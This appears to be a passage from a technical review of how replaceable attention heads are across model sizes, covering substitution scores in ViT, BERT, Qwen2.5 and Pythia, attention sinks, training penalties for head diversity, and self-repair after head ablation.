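Chen and colleagues applied CFS to three families of pretrained models: ViT image classifiers, BERT, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. In each family, the heads of the largest model were easier to replace than those of the smallest. The number of separate roles per layer still grew with model size in BERT and Qwen2.5. In ViT, it grew from Tiny to Base and then fell in Large, at least in the one layer they measured.

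### The three families

| Model | Heads per layer | Raw Oracle | Matched-2 | Cover/H | Rank/H | Separate roles per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 3 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| ViT-Small | 6 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 5.2 |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 8.7 |
| ViT-Large | 16 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 7.4 |
| BERT-Tiny | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
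| BERT-Small | 8 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 7.9 |
| BERT-Base | 12 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 11.7 |
| BERT-Large | 16 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 25.7 |

The last column is the effective functional rank, which is Rank/H multiplied by the number of heads. The ViT scores come from 512 images and only the final layer of each model. The Qwen2.5 scores come from 32 passages of 128 tokens and three layers, about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model. For BERT, Chen and colleagues used 32 texts with eight masked tokens in each. They give no confidence intervals for these comparisons.

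*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) lists head counts of 12, 28 and 40 for three of the Qwen2.5 models. Chen and colleagues state the count for ViT-Base, and the remaining counts are those of the standard designs. The scores are consistent with the standard count for ViT-Tiny, where Raw Oracle and Matched-2 are identical, as they must be if each head has only two possible substitutes.

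Performance improved steadily with size in ViT, whose accuracy rose from 77% to 87%, and in Qwen2.5, whose loss fell from 2.70 to 2.31. BERT's loss fell from 4.59 in Tiny to 3.03 in Small, but was slightly higher in Base (3.09) and Large (3.10). From Small upward, BERT therefore shows what happened as models grew without getting better at this test.

BERT's trend is also weak. Its coverage scores are equivalent to having 2 spare heads out of 256 in Small, 2 out of 384 in Base and 30 out of 512 in Large. Almost all of the change occurs between Base and Large.

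The scores are more useful for comparing models within a family than between families. Rescaling one head has to repair only a single prediction in an image model, but in BERT the same factor has to repair the predictions for eight masked tokens at once, which is harder. This could explain why BERT's heads look so much less replaceable than ViT's, even if the two kinds of model are organised similarly.

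### More roles, but a smaller share

From Qwen2.5-1.5B to Qwen2.5-14B, the number of heads per layer grows by a factor of 3.3, from 12 to 40, while the number of separate roles grows by a factor of 2.4, from 10.9 to 25.7. The larger model therefore has more separate roles, but fewer per head. Its 28 additional heads per layer come with 14.8 additional roles, or about half a role per additional head.

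Coverage also increases 2.4-fold. At the chosen recovery threshold, an average of 11.5 heads can stand in for the whole layer in the smallest model and 28.0 in the largest.

These are counts per layer, and the largest model also has more layers. According to Hu and colleagues, the 1.5B and 7B models have 28 layers each and the 14B model has 48. If the three measured layers are typical, the totals are roughly as follows:

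| Model | Parameters | Heads in the whole model | Separate roles, summed over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 336 | 304 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 784 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 billion | 1,920 | 1,232 |

Parameters grow by a factor of 9.6, heads by 5.7 and roles by about 4. The role totals count a role twice if heads in two different layers fill it, so the true totals may be lower.

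In ViT, heads and roles both increase up to Base. From Base to Large, the number of heads rises from 12 to 16, but the number of roles falls from 8.7 to 7.4 and the number of heads needed for coverage falls from 7.2 to 5.5. In this layer, Large has less independent structure than Base, both in total and relative to its number of heads.

That result for the final layer can't be extended to the whole model. ViT-Large has 24 layers and ViT-Base has 12, so Large could have more roles in total even with fewer in its final layer. The final layer is also unusual because only its own feed-forward block and the classifier come after its heads. When Chen and colleagues followed another image model through training, substitution patterns developed differently in layers 3, 7 and 11.

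### Is it only a matter of having more candidates?

Each head has 11 candidate substitutes in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 39 in Qwen2.5-14B, which by itself tends to raise Raw Oracle in the larger model.

Chen and colleagues argue that this isn't a flaw, because the additional candidates are part of the larger model and give it more ways to replace a head. That is reasonable if the question is whether a substitute exists. But it doesn't show that a typical pair of heads is more interchangeable in a larger model, so they also report Matched-2.

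In Qwen2.5, Matched-2 rises at every step, by 69% overall, compared with 63% for Raw Oracle. Raw Oracle is 1.6 to 1.7 times Matched-2 in all four models. This ratio of the best candidate to the best of two is no larger with 39 candidates than with 11, so the number of candidates doesn't seem to drive the trend in this family.

In ViT, by contrast, Raw Oracle rises from 0.34 in Tiny to 0.41 in Small, while Matched-2 falls from 0.34 to 0.29. The typical substitute gets worse, but each head has five possible substitutes instead of two. Matched-2 then stays level in Base and rises to 0.37 in Large, so only the step from Base to Large shows pairs of heads becoming clearly more interchangeable.

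BERT-Tiny has two heads per layer, so each head has only one candidate instead of two to choose between. Across the other three BERT models, Matched-2 goes from 0.06 to 0.05 to 0.07, with no clear trend.

Rank/H also depends on the number of heads. To estimate how much this matters, suppose each of H heads can replace every other with the same score S. The table of scores then has one singular value of 1 + (H − 1)S and H − 1 singular values of 1 − S. With 12 heads, an S of 0.16 reproduces the Rank/H of 0.91 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With 40 heads, as in Qwen2.5-14B, the same S would give a Rank/H of 0.81. The measured value is 0.64, which would require an S of about 0.26.

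By this estimate, the larger number of heads accounts for a little over a third of the fall in Rank/H. For ViT, the same calculation uses an S of 0.31, the value that reproduces ViT-Base's Rank/H. It predicts a Rank/H of about 0.69 (11 roles) for ViT-Large, far above the measured 0.46 (7.4 roles). These figures are approximate because real scores vary from pair to pair, but head count alone is unlikely to explain the decline in either family.

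### Idle heads and narrower predictions

A layer with more heads may depend less on each one. If more heads in larger models contribute too little to pass the damage threshold for CFS, Rank/H declines because those heads contribute little rather than because other heads can replace them.

This problem would have to affect roughly a fifth of the heads in the 14B model to produce the remaining fall in Qwen2.5 by itself. Chen and colleagues don't report how many heads they excluded from each model. In their smaller test of 72 heads on 12 images, all 864 removals passed the threshold, but that test covered only one image model. Matched-2 is less exposed to the problem because it averages only over heads whose removal has a measurable effect, and it still rises in Qwen2.5.

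Better predictions could also raise the scores. If a model spreads its probability over fewer tokens, its output can change in fewer directions, which raises the chance score of about 1/*d* for unrelated heads. Every pair of heads then tends to score higher, whatever the heads do.

Perplexity gives a rough idea of how many tokens a prediction is spread over. Converting the reported losses gives 14.9 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 10.1 for Qwen2.5-14B:

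| Model | Perplexity | Matched-2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9 | 0.162 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.2 | 0.195 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7 | 0.218 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1 | 0.275 | 2.8 |

In Qwen2.5, Matched-2 rises by 69%, but its product with perplexity rises by only about 15%. Much of the rise in Matched-2 could therefore come from narrower predictions rather than from heads becoming more similar in what they do. BERT is consistent with this explanation, since neither its perplexity nor its Matched-2 score changes much from Small to Large.

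This calculation is suggestive at best. It uses only four models, and many other quantities also change steadily with size. ViT doesn't fit the pattern, because Matched-2 is higher in Tiny than in the more accurate Small. A proper test would compare models of different sizes on inputs where their predictions are equally uncertain.

### Other differences between the models

Qwen2.5's heads are only partly separate, because each computes its own queries but shares keys and values with several others. Queries and keys together determine which tokens a head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. Heads that share values might be easier to exchange. Based on the counts Hu and colleagues list, 6 heads share each set of keys and values in the 1.5B model, 7 in the 7B model and 5 in the 14B model.

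Each head shares its keys and values with 5 of its 11 possible substitutes in the smallest model, but with only 4 of 39 in the largest. If sharing makes heads interchangeable, it should make substitution easier in the smallest model, so it can't explain the trend.

Head width doesn't confound the comparison either, because Chen and colleagues left out the 0.5B model, whose heads are half as wide as the others'. But depth and training can still vary with model size.

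The amount of training data may affect how distinct heads become. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, found that heads devoted to syntactic relations appear in BERT as the training dataset grows. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that this specialisation can begin abruptly once there is enough data. A large model's heads might therefore be less specialised because it had too little training data for its size. Comparing finished models can't distinguish this from an effect of size itself.

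### Larger models have more inactive heads

Most other recent comparisons across model sizes measure whether heads are active, not whether they can replace one another. Many heads in language models attend almost entirely to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. The vector they copy from that token is usually close to zero, so they add little to the residual stream.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted these heads in three Llama 3.1 models from Meta, using 170 prompts. A head counted as a sink if it gave the first token more than 80% of its attention on average. Subtracting the sinks from the total gives the last column:

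| Model | Total heads | Share that are sinks | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% | 553 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% | 1,357 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% | 3,501 |

The number of other heads grows by a factor of 6.3 while the total grows by a factor of almost 16, so their share falls from 54% to 22%. Qwen2.5 shows the same pattern, although the two studies count different things.

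Head width can affect such comparisons. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that widening heads from 8 to 128 numbers steadily increased the share of sinks, while adding heads of a fixed width had a small effect. All three Llama models use heads 128 numbers wide, so width can't explain the rise across them.

In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in more model families. Using 500 school mathematics problems, they measured each head's activity as the average share of its attention that did not go to a sink. Activity was concentrated in fewer heads in the larger models of the Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. They present this comparison as heatmaps without summary numbers, so the size of the change is unclear.

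Their models include Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B, which makes idle heads a more serious problem for the CFS scores. Some of the fall in Rank/H may reflect heads that do very little on the texts Chen and colleagues used.

*Softpick* (2025) allows a comparison that doesn't rely on sinks, because its models use a modified attention formula that lets a head give no attention to any token. Dead heads, whose output is almost zero, made up 9% of heads in a model with 340 million parameters and 21% in one with 1.8 billion. With a looser threshold, the shares were 23% and 50%. The share of dead heads was still well below its early peak in both models when training ended, so longer training might have changed the gap.

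A head that seems inactive may still be useful. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends to the first token most of the time but responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe. On text without apostrophes, it would look idle even if no other head could replace it. They also argue that attention sinks are useful because they keep information from different tokens from mixing too much, a danger that grows with the number of layers and heads. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) considers the vectors that heads copy and the outputs they produce as well as their attention weights, since a head can be inactive in several ways.

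Fu and colleagues tested whether attention to the first token carries useful information. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, they set the first token's value vector to zero in heads that gave it more than 75% of their attention. The average score on nine benchmarks hardly changed, from 70.36 to 70.38 in the smaller model and from 66.91 to 67.09 in the larger. Setting it to zero in every head lowered the smaller model's average by about six points. So in heads above the 75% threshold, attention to the first token seems to contribute almost nothing, but their attention to other tokens may still matter.

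### Similarity and specialisation

Sinks also make it harder to measure how similar heads are. Two heads that both attend almost entirely to the first token have nearly identical attention patterns, even if they respond to different words when active. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (2026) covers ten models in five families and finds that attention to the first token grows with model size within each family. Including or excluding that token can reverse which of two heads counts as more similar to a third. If heads measure as more similar in larger models, this could therefore be mostly because they attend more to the first token.

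Splitting attention into more heads can make the heads look more distinct. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) reports that in models with a modified architecture and a fixed width of 512, the distinctness of attention patterns rose from 0.42 with 4 heads per layer to 0.85 with 16, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Chen and colleagues' own models of fixed size suggested the opposite, since Rank/H fell when they split attention into more heads. The two results are compatible because the similarity of two heads' attention patterns is a poor guide to whether one head can replace the other.

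*Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) instead measures how well a linear formula can predict the output of attention from the residual stream entering the layer. The score was 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for GPT-2 Medium, which is about three times as large. This suggests that attention in the larger model adds less information that the current position doesn't already have. But the larger model's residual stream is wider, so the formula has more numbers to work with and might predict better for that reason alone.

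The clearest apparent exception to the shrinking share is in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026). Xu looked for heads with a recognisable attention pattern, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. Pythia, a family of research models, had 27 such heads out of 144 (19%) at 160 million parameters and 65 out of 384 (17%) at 410 million. The number more than doubled, but Xu describes the share as conserved across sizes.

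However, the method makes a stable share likely. Xu ranked the heads by how much their outputs varied with the text during training, and classified only the top 30 in the smaller model and the top 80 in the larger. Each group is 21% of its model's heads, so the share of all heads classified as having a recognisable pattern could not exceed 21% in either model. Among the heads examined, the proportion with a recognisable pattern fell from 90% in the smaller model to 81% in the larger.

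Xu also counted attention to the first token as a recognisable pattern. Six heads in the smaller model and 20 in the larger have this pattern. Without them, the share of heads with a recognisable pattern falls from about 15% in the smaller model to 12% in the larger, though the number still doubles. Xu separately counted heads that attend to the token right after an earlier copy of the current one, using attention to random positions as the baseline. These heads made up about 18% of the total in both models, but between 5% and 27% in three models with about a billion active parameters. So differences between families at one size can be much larger than the difference between two sizes in one family.

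## Do better models have less redundancy when training is controlled?

Pretrained models of different sizes often also differ in their training. To remove this difference, Chen and colleagues trained seven small language models from scratch, based on the design of GPT-2. The models shared a tokenizer, training text, context length, token budget and optimisation method, but differed in width, depth or number of heads. They conclude that models with more independent heads perform better for their size. But much of the evidence weakens or reverses when the number of candidate substitutes is held constant.

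### Making a model wider or deeper

The baseline model has 12 layers, a width of 768, 12 heads per layer and a validation loss (loss on text held out from training) of 3.5752. Two other models have the same depth but a different width, and two have the same width but a different depth. Every head in these five models is 64 numbers wide, so a wider model has more heads per layer.

| Width | Layers | Heads per layer | Parameters (millions) | Raw Oracle | Matched-2 | Cover/H | Rank/H |
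|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 12 | 9 | 77.40 | 0.1882 | 0.1140 | 0.9826 | 0.9550 |
| 768 | 12 | 12 | 124.44 | 0.2125 | 0.1241 | 0.9766 | 0.9335 |
| 1,152 | 12 | 18 | 250.36 | 0.2522 | 0.1325 | 0.9497 | 0.8994 |
| 768 | 9 | 12 | 103.18 | 0.2406 | 0.1264 | 0.9236 | 0.9159 |
| 768 | 18 | 12 | 166.97 | 0.2154 | 0.1334 | 0.9722 | 0.9286 |

Making the baseline 50% wider or 50% deeper lowered the loss. The extra width raised Raw Oracle by 0.0397, but the extra depth raised it by only 0.0029. Chen and colleagues report that the extra depth also lowered the loss more per added parameter. They take this as a sign that a larger share of the added capacity went into independent functions when the model grew deeper. They caution that the experiment doesn't show that depth is better than width in general.

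The contrast in substitutability disappears under Matched-2, which allows every head two candidate substitutes regardless of layer size. Matched-2 rose by 0.0084 with the extra width and by 0.0093 with the extra depth. Each head has 17 possible substitutes in the wider model and 11 in the baseline and the deeper model. If Raw Oracle had risen only in proportion to Matched-2, widening would have raised it by about 0.014. The additional candidates could account for the remaining 0.025 of the increase.

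Head count affects Rank/H here too. If every pair of heads had the same score, chosen to match the baseline's Rank/H of 0.934, going from 12 to 18 heads without changing that score would lower Rank/H to about 0.911. The measured value is 0.899, so by this estimate head count explains about two-thirds of the fall.

Raw Oracle can also differ considerably between models with the same number of candidates. It is 0.0281 higher in the nine-layer model than in the baseline, a difference about 70% as large as the effect of widening. If this is a real effect of depth, it supports Chen and colleagues, because going from 9 to 12 layers lowered both the loss and substitutability. But the difference could also be chance variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues don't report training these models again with different random seeds, although they used three seeds in other experiments.

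CFS is also poorly suited to comparing width with depth, because it tests substitution only between heads in the same layer. If a new layer repeated the work of the layer below it, the scores within each layer could barely change. Raw Oracle could therefore miss the kind of redundancy that extra layers are most likely to add.

### The cost of each added head

The wider and deeper models each have 216 heads in total, compared with 144 in the baseline. Multiplying these totals by Rank/H gives about 194 separate roles in the wider model, 201 in the deeper one and 134 in the baseline. Ignoring any overlap between layers, widening and deepening added nearly the same number of roles, 60 and 66.

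Widening the baseline by 50% added 126 million parameters, while deepening it by 50% added 43 million. Most of a layer's parameters are in matrices whose size grows with the square of the width, so a layer that is 50% wider has about 2.25 times as many parameters. Adding 50% more layers increases the layers' total parameters by only 50%. Deepening added about three times as many roles per added parameter as widening, almost entirely because each added head came with fewer parameters. Greater independence among the added heads contributed very little.

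The comparison of loss per added parameter is also uneven, because returns diminish and a small increase in size should therefore gain more per parameter than a large one. Even if a model's shape made no difference, growing from 124 to 167 million parameters would lower the loss by about a third more per added parameter than growing from 124 to 250 million, according to the scaling formula with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted. A fairer test would compare widening and deepening the baseline by the same number of parameters.

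Because the models were trained on the same number of tokens, the wider model also had half as many tokens per parameter as the baseline, and the deeper model had three-quarters as many. If the larger models were trained on too little text to make full use of their parameters, the wider one was at a greater disadvantage.

Whether adding depth or width lowers the loss more per added parameter depends on how deep the model already is. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) lists the losses of small language models trained on 6.4 billion tokens each. Starting from 8 layers and a width of 512, doubling the depth lowered the loss by 0.108 and added 25 million parameters. Doubling the width lowered it by 0.137 but added 127 million, so depth lowered the loss about four times as much per added parameter. Starting from 16 layers at the same width, however, adding 8 layers raised the loss from 3.435 to 3.468,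 whereas doubling the width lowered it to 3.128.

### Dividing the same model into more heads

The models that differ only in how many heads divide each layer's attention have 124.44 million parameters each. The one with 12 heads is the baseline from the previous comparison:

| Heads per layer | Numbers per head | Validation loss | Raw Oracle | Matched-2 | Rank/H | Separate roles per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
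| 6 | 128 | 3.5707 | 0.2012 | 0.1413 | 0.9507 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 64 | 3.5752 | 0.2125 | 0.1241 | 0.9335 | 11.2 |
| 24 | 32 | 3.5780 | 0.2583 | 0.1371 | 0.8725 | 20.9 |

The model with 6 heads per layer has the lowest loss, the lowest Raw Oracle and the highest Rank/H. Chen and colleagues therefore associate better performance at a fixed size with less substitutability and a larger share of independent structure. They do not claim causation, because changing the number of heads also changes what each head can compute.

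The answer depends on the measure. The best model has the highest Matched-2 score of the three, so by that measure its heads are the easiest to replace. It also has the fewest separate roles. The best model appears least redundant only on Raw Oracle and Rank/H, the measures that depend on the number of heads or candidates.

The increase in the number of heads could by itself explain the fall in Rank/H. If every pair of heads had the same score of about 0.154, Rank/H would match the measured 0.951 with 6 heads and would be about 0.86 with 24, slightly below the measured 0.8725. The heads of the 24-head model therefore need not be any more interchangeable, pair by pair, than those of the 6-head model.

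Large pretrained models may score higher because their predictions are narrower. That matters little here because the three models predict almost equally well, with perplexities from 35.5 to 35.8.

For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about large differences in performance. The losses span only 0.0073, roughly the improvement the scaling formula predicts from 3% more parameters. Chance differences between runs could account for part of that range. *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (2026) measured such differences in another set of language models, with five runs for each of five mixtures of two kinds of attention head. The standard deviation of the validation loss across seeds was between 0.0007 and 0.0027.

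If Chen and colleagues' models vary by similar amounts, the difference between two models with the same configuration would have a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.004. The gap between the 6-head and 24-head models is then probably real, but the smaller gaps between each of them and the 12-head model might not be. Even a real gap could have a simpler explanation than redundancy. Queries and keys in the 24-head model have 32 numbers each, a quarter as many as in the 6-head model, so its heads may be worse at distinguishing the tokens they should attend to.

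### Performance and substitution during training

Following one model through training keeps the architecture fixed while performance improves. Chen and colleagues did this with a small image model trained for 100 epochs (passes through its training data). At several points during training, they measured substitution between heads in layers 3, 7 and 11, using the same 512 images each time.

Performance improved steadily, but the substitution scores changed unevenly. After 25 epochs, the pattern of which heads in layer 11 could replace which others had a similarity of 0.61 to the final pattern. The similarity fell to 0.24 after 50 epochs and rose to 0.79 after 75, when layer 3 had reached 0.84 and layer 7 only 0.43. Coverage and effective rank also changed differently from layer to layer.

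A model can therefore keep improving while its heads' relations to one another move away from their final pattern. This does not show whether less redundancy would make the model better, because similarity to the final pattern measures how settled the substitutions between heads are, not how much redundancy they have. The results also come from a single training run.

The earliest scores are particularly hard to interpret. After one epoch, removing a head changed the output by a divergence of only about 0.00001, which is the threshold below which Chen and colleagues exclude a head. Heads at that stage have hardly any measurable function to replace, so low substitutability does not mean that their functions are independent.

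Individual heads can also change in importance during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tests how well language models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words after selected heads are removed. In a 14-million-parameter model, removing one head from layer 3 did more harm early in training, while removing another from the same layer did more harm later. In a 410-million-parameter model, removing the selected heads had a small effect on average and no clear effect in the layer that performed best. Overlap between heads could explain the weaker effect, but two models are too few to attribute the difference to size.

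### Training heads to differ

A causal test would keep the architecture fixed, discourage heads from being interchangeable during training, and check whether the loss falls. Chen and colleagues propose such an experiment as a next step but did not run it. Related experiments go back to at least 2018, but most penalise similarity between heads rather than replaceability, so they test the idea only indirectly.

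There is some theoretical reason to expect less redundancy to help. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) treats the heads of a layer as an ensemble, a set of estimators whose errors partly cancel when averaged. Under its assumptions, a term in a bound on the error is smallest when the matrices that produce the heads' keys are orthogonal, meaning that each head reads different directions of the residual stream. However, the bound may not track the error of a real transformer.

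*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified model of a single attention layer. The heads specialise in stages during training, and the redundant ones add lasting noise to the predictions unless the attention formula suppresses them. The paper contrasts this with work on another simplified task, inferring a numerical relation from examples in the input, where redundant components eventually do no harm.

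Early experiments on language were encouraging. *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization* (2018) added terms rewarding differences between heads to the training objective of translation models, and reported better results across language pairs. *Repulsive Attention* (2020) used a different method to push heads apart during training. Removing single heads afterwards did more harm than in an ordinary transformer, and no removal seemed to improve performance, whereas some did in the translation model of Michel and colleagues. These ablations show that individual heads became more important, but not whether other heads could have replaced them.

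Heads may also become similar because of how they learn. *Analysis of Self-Attention Head Diversity for Conformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) found that heads in speech recognition models became significantly correlated during training. More diverse heads had less correlated gradients, which determine how training adjusts their parameters.

Training attention heads to differ from each other can reduce accuracy. *Efficient Neural Controlled Differential Equations via Attentive Kernel Smoothing* (2026) describes a time-series classifier that uses several attention heads but is not a standard transformer. A penalty on similar attention patterns reduced the highest similarity between heads, but accuracy fell from 92.05% to 87.50%. The penalty may have stopped heads from attending to the same useful part of the input.

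Some redundancy could also help a model learn. *Beyond Parallelism* (2025) suggests that extra heads may help during training even if they are redundant by the end, since researchers usually prune heads from finished models. This fits a result from Voita and colleagues, whose pruned translation model did better than one trained from the start with the same number of heads. If extra heads do help, a penalty that removed redundancy from the beginning could remove that benefit.

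A more recent experiment on a language model improved some of the model's abilities but not its predictions of text. Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, argue that ordinary training does not directly penalize duplication among heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B using adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, and added a penalty for correlated heads and a second term meant to coordinate the heads. They compared it with a model that had the same kind of adapters but ordinary training, and averaged the results over three seeds.

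Scores on six tests of hallucination, the tendency to produce false statements, improved by about 8% on average. Loss on Wikipedia text rose slightly, from 0.784 to 0.786 bits per byte (lower is better), while the older disagreement penalty gave 0.777. The averages come without a measure of their spread, so differences this small may be noise. An average over five tests of knowledge and language, including the Wikipedia test, fell by only 0.1%.

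It is not clear that the training made the heads less redundant overall. Chakrabarti and Balachundar measured coupling between heads by combining the similarity of their output matrices with the similarity of their training signals. Coupling rose by an average of 0.010 among 24 pairs of heads in the same group and hardly changed among 67 other pairs. They interpret the rise as useful coordination within groups. These results mean the improvement on hallucination tests cannot simply be credited to heads becoming more independent.

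The largest related experiment concerns the weights of the whole network rather than the functions of its heads. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, trained language models with 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters. They divided the rows of each weight matrix into groups and forced the rows within a group to be orthogonal. The control models treated row lengths the same way, with a learnable length for each row, but had no constraint on the angles between rows.

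Orthogonality brought no reliable improvement. In the 360-million-parameter model, making rows orthogonal in groups of 8 raised the loss by about 0.001, and groups of 32 raised it by 0.004 to 0.005. Much larger groups were clearly worse. Part of the increase comes from lost flexibility, because a square matrix whose rows must all be orthogonal and of fixed length has only about half as many numbers free to vary. Restoring that flexibility almost eliminated the penalty for groups of 32, but the constrained models still did not reliably beat the control.

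The constraint also had little similarity to remove, since rows in the control model had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.025 for random directions. Rows of weights can therefore be nearly orthogonal whether or not their heads can replace one another. The experiment did not test softer penalties, which encourage orthogonality without requiring it, or measure how well heads could replace one another.

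It does give a reason to be cautious about reported gains from making parts of a network more distinct. The researchers re-examined five methods that had seemed to benefit from orthogonality. In each case, they traced the gain to something else, such as the baseline's numerical precision, the length of training or control over the size of the weights. One method's advantage shrank from 0.031 to 0.009 when they stored the baseline's parameters more precisely, and longer training reversed it.

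## Do larger models repair damage better when heads are removed?

Chen and colleagues made up for a removed head by tuning another one, and this worked better in larger models. Models also make up for some of the damage without any tuning, which is called self-repair. In the most direct test so far, the larger models of one family repaired themselves worse, which is not what we might expect if larger models have more spare parts. However, much of the smallest model's recovery did not come from spare parts.

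### The Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in the backup heads of GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for it in every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds directly to the logit (the score before conversion into a probability) of the model's top token. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

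For most prompts and layers, replacing a layer's output lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect on it. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because the replacement removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. Often a later attention layer added more to the same token's logit, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest for the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

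This model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout had been proposed as one explanation for self-repair because it might teach a network to cope with losing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They defined self-repair as a head's direct effect on the output minus the drop in the output when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect.

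Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, not from other heads or feed-forward blocks. When removing a head shrinks the residual stream, the normalisation scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

### Copy suppression

A model can also recover because a component that was counteracting the removed head stops doing so. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that works this way. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour, called copy suppression, accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

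Suppose a copying head adds 1 to a logit and a suppressing head responds by subtracting 0.7, so together they add 0.3. Removing the copying head leaves nothing to suppress, so both contributions disappear and the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Self-repair is therefore 0.7, although no other head has done any copying. In the task with two names that Gong and colleagues used, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small.

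*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) extends this into a general challenge to the usual view of self-repair. It proposes that a later component may already oppose the removed one in the intact model, and that the ablation merely lifts this opposition. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found such opposition between whole layers. Adjacent layers partly reversed each other's contributions in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer changed its correction accordingly. Self-repair therefore does not by itself show that a model contains a replacement for the removed component.

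### Separating release from backup

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the release of suppression separately from other responses. They used the same kind of task as Gong and colleagues, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

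Retrieval heads attend to the correct name and raise its logit, while copy-suppression heads lower it. Gupta and colleagues switched off the retrieval heads that contributed most to the margin, and accounted for the result as follows:

H = D − R − B − N

- D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the removed heads no longer make to the margin.
- R, the release, is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract from the margin.
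- B, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and feed-forward blocks.
- N is the change due to the final normalisation.
- H, the harm, is how far the margin actually falls.

The equation holds by definition, so it divides up the repair without explaining it. In one test on Pythia-410M, the removed heads had contributed 0.797 to the margin. The copy-suppression heads then subtracted 0.583 less, other components added 0.161, and normalisation added 0.120. The harm was 0.797 − 0.583 − 0.161 − 0.120 = −0.067, which is negative because the margin ended slightly above its original value.

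### From 410 million to 12 billion parameters

The Pythia models suit this comparison because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. Removing the same number of heads damages some models more than others, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at similar deficits instead.

In one comparison, they used 1,000 prompts to estimate what would happen in each model at a deficit of exactly 0.5. The 410M model restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The 12B model restored about 0.12, which left 0.38 as harm. They also ran a separate test on 2,000 new prompts, with deficits of about 0.8:

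| Model | Deficit D | Release R | Backup B | Normalisation N | Harm H | Share of deficit restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
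| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

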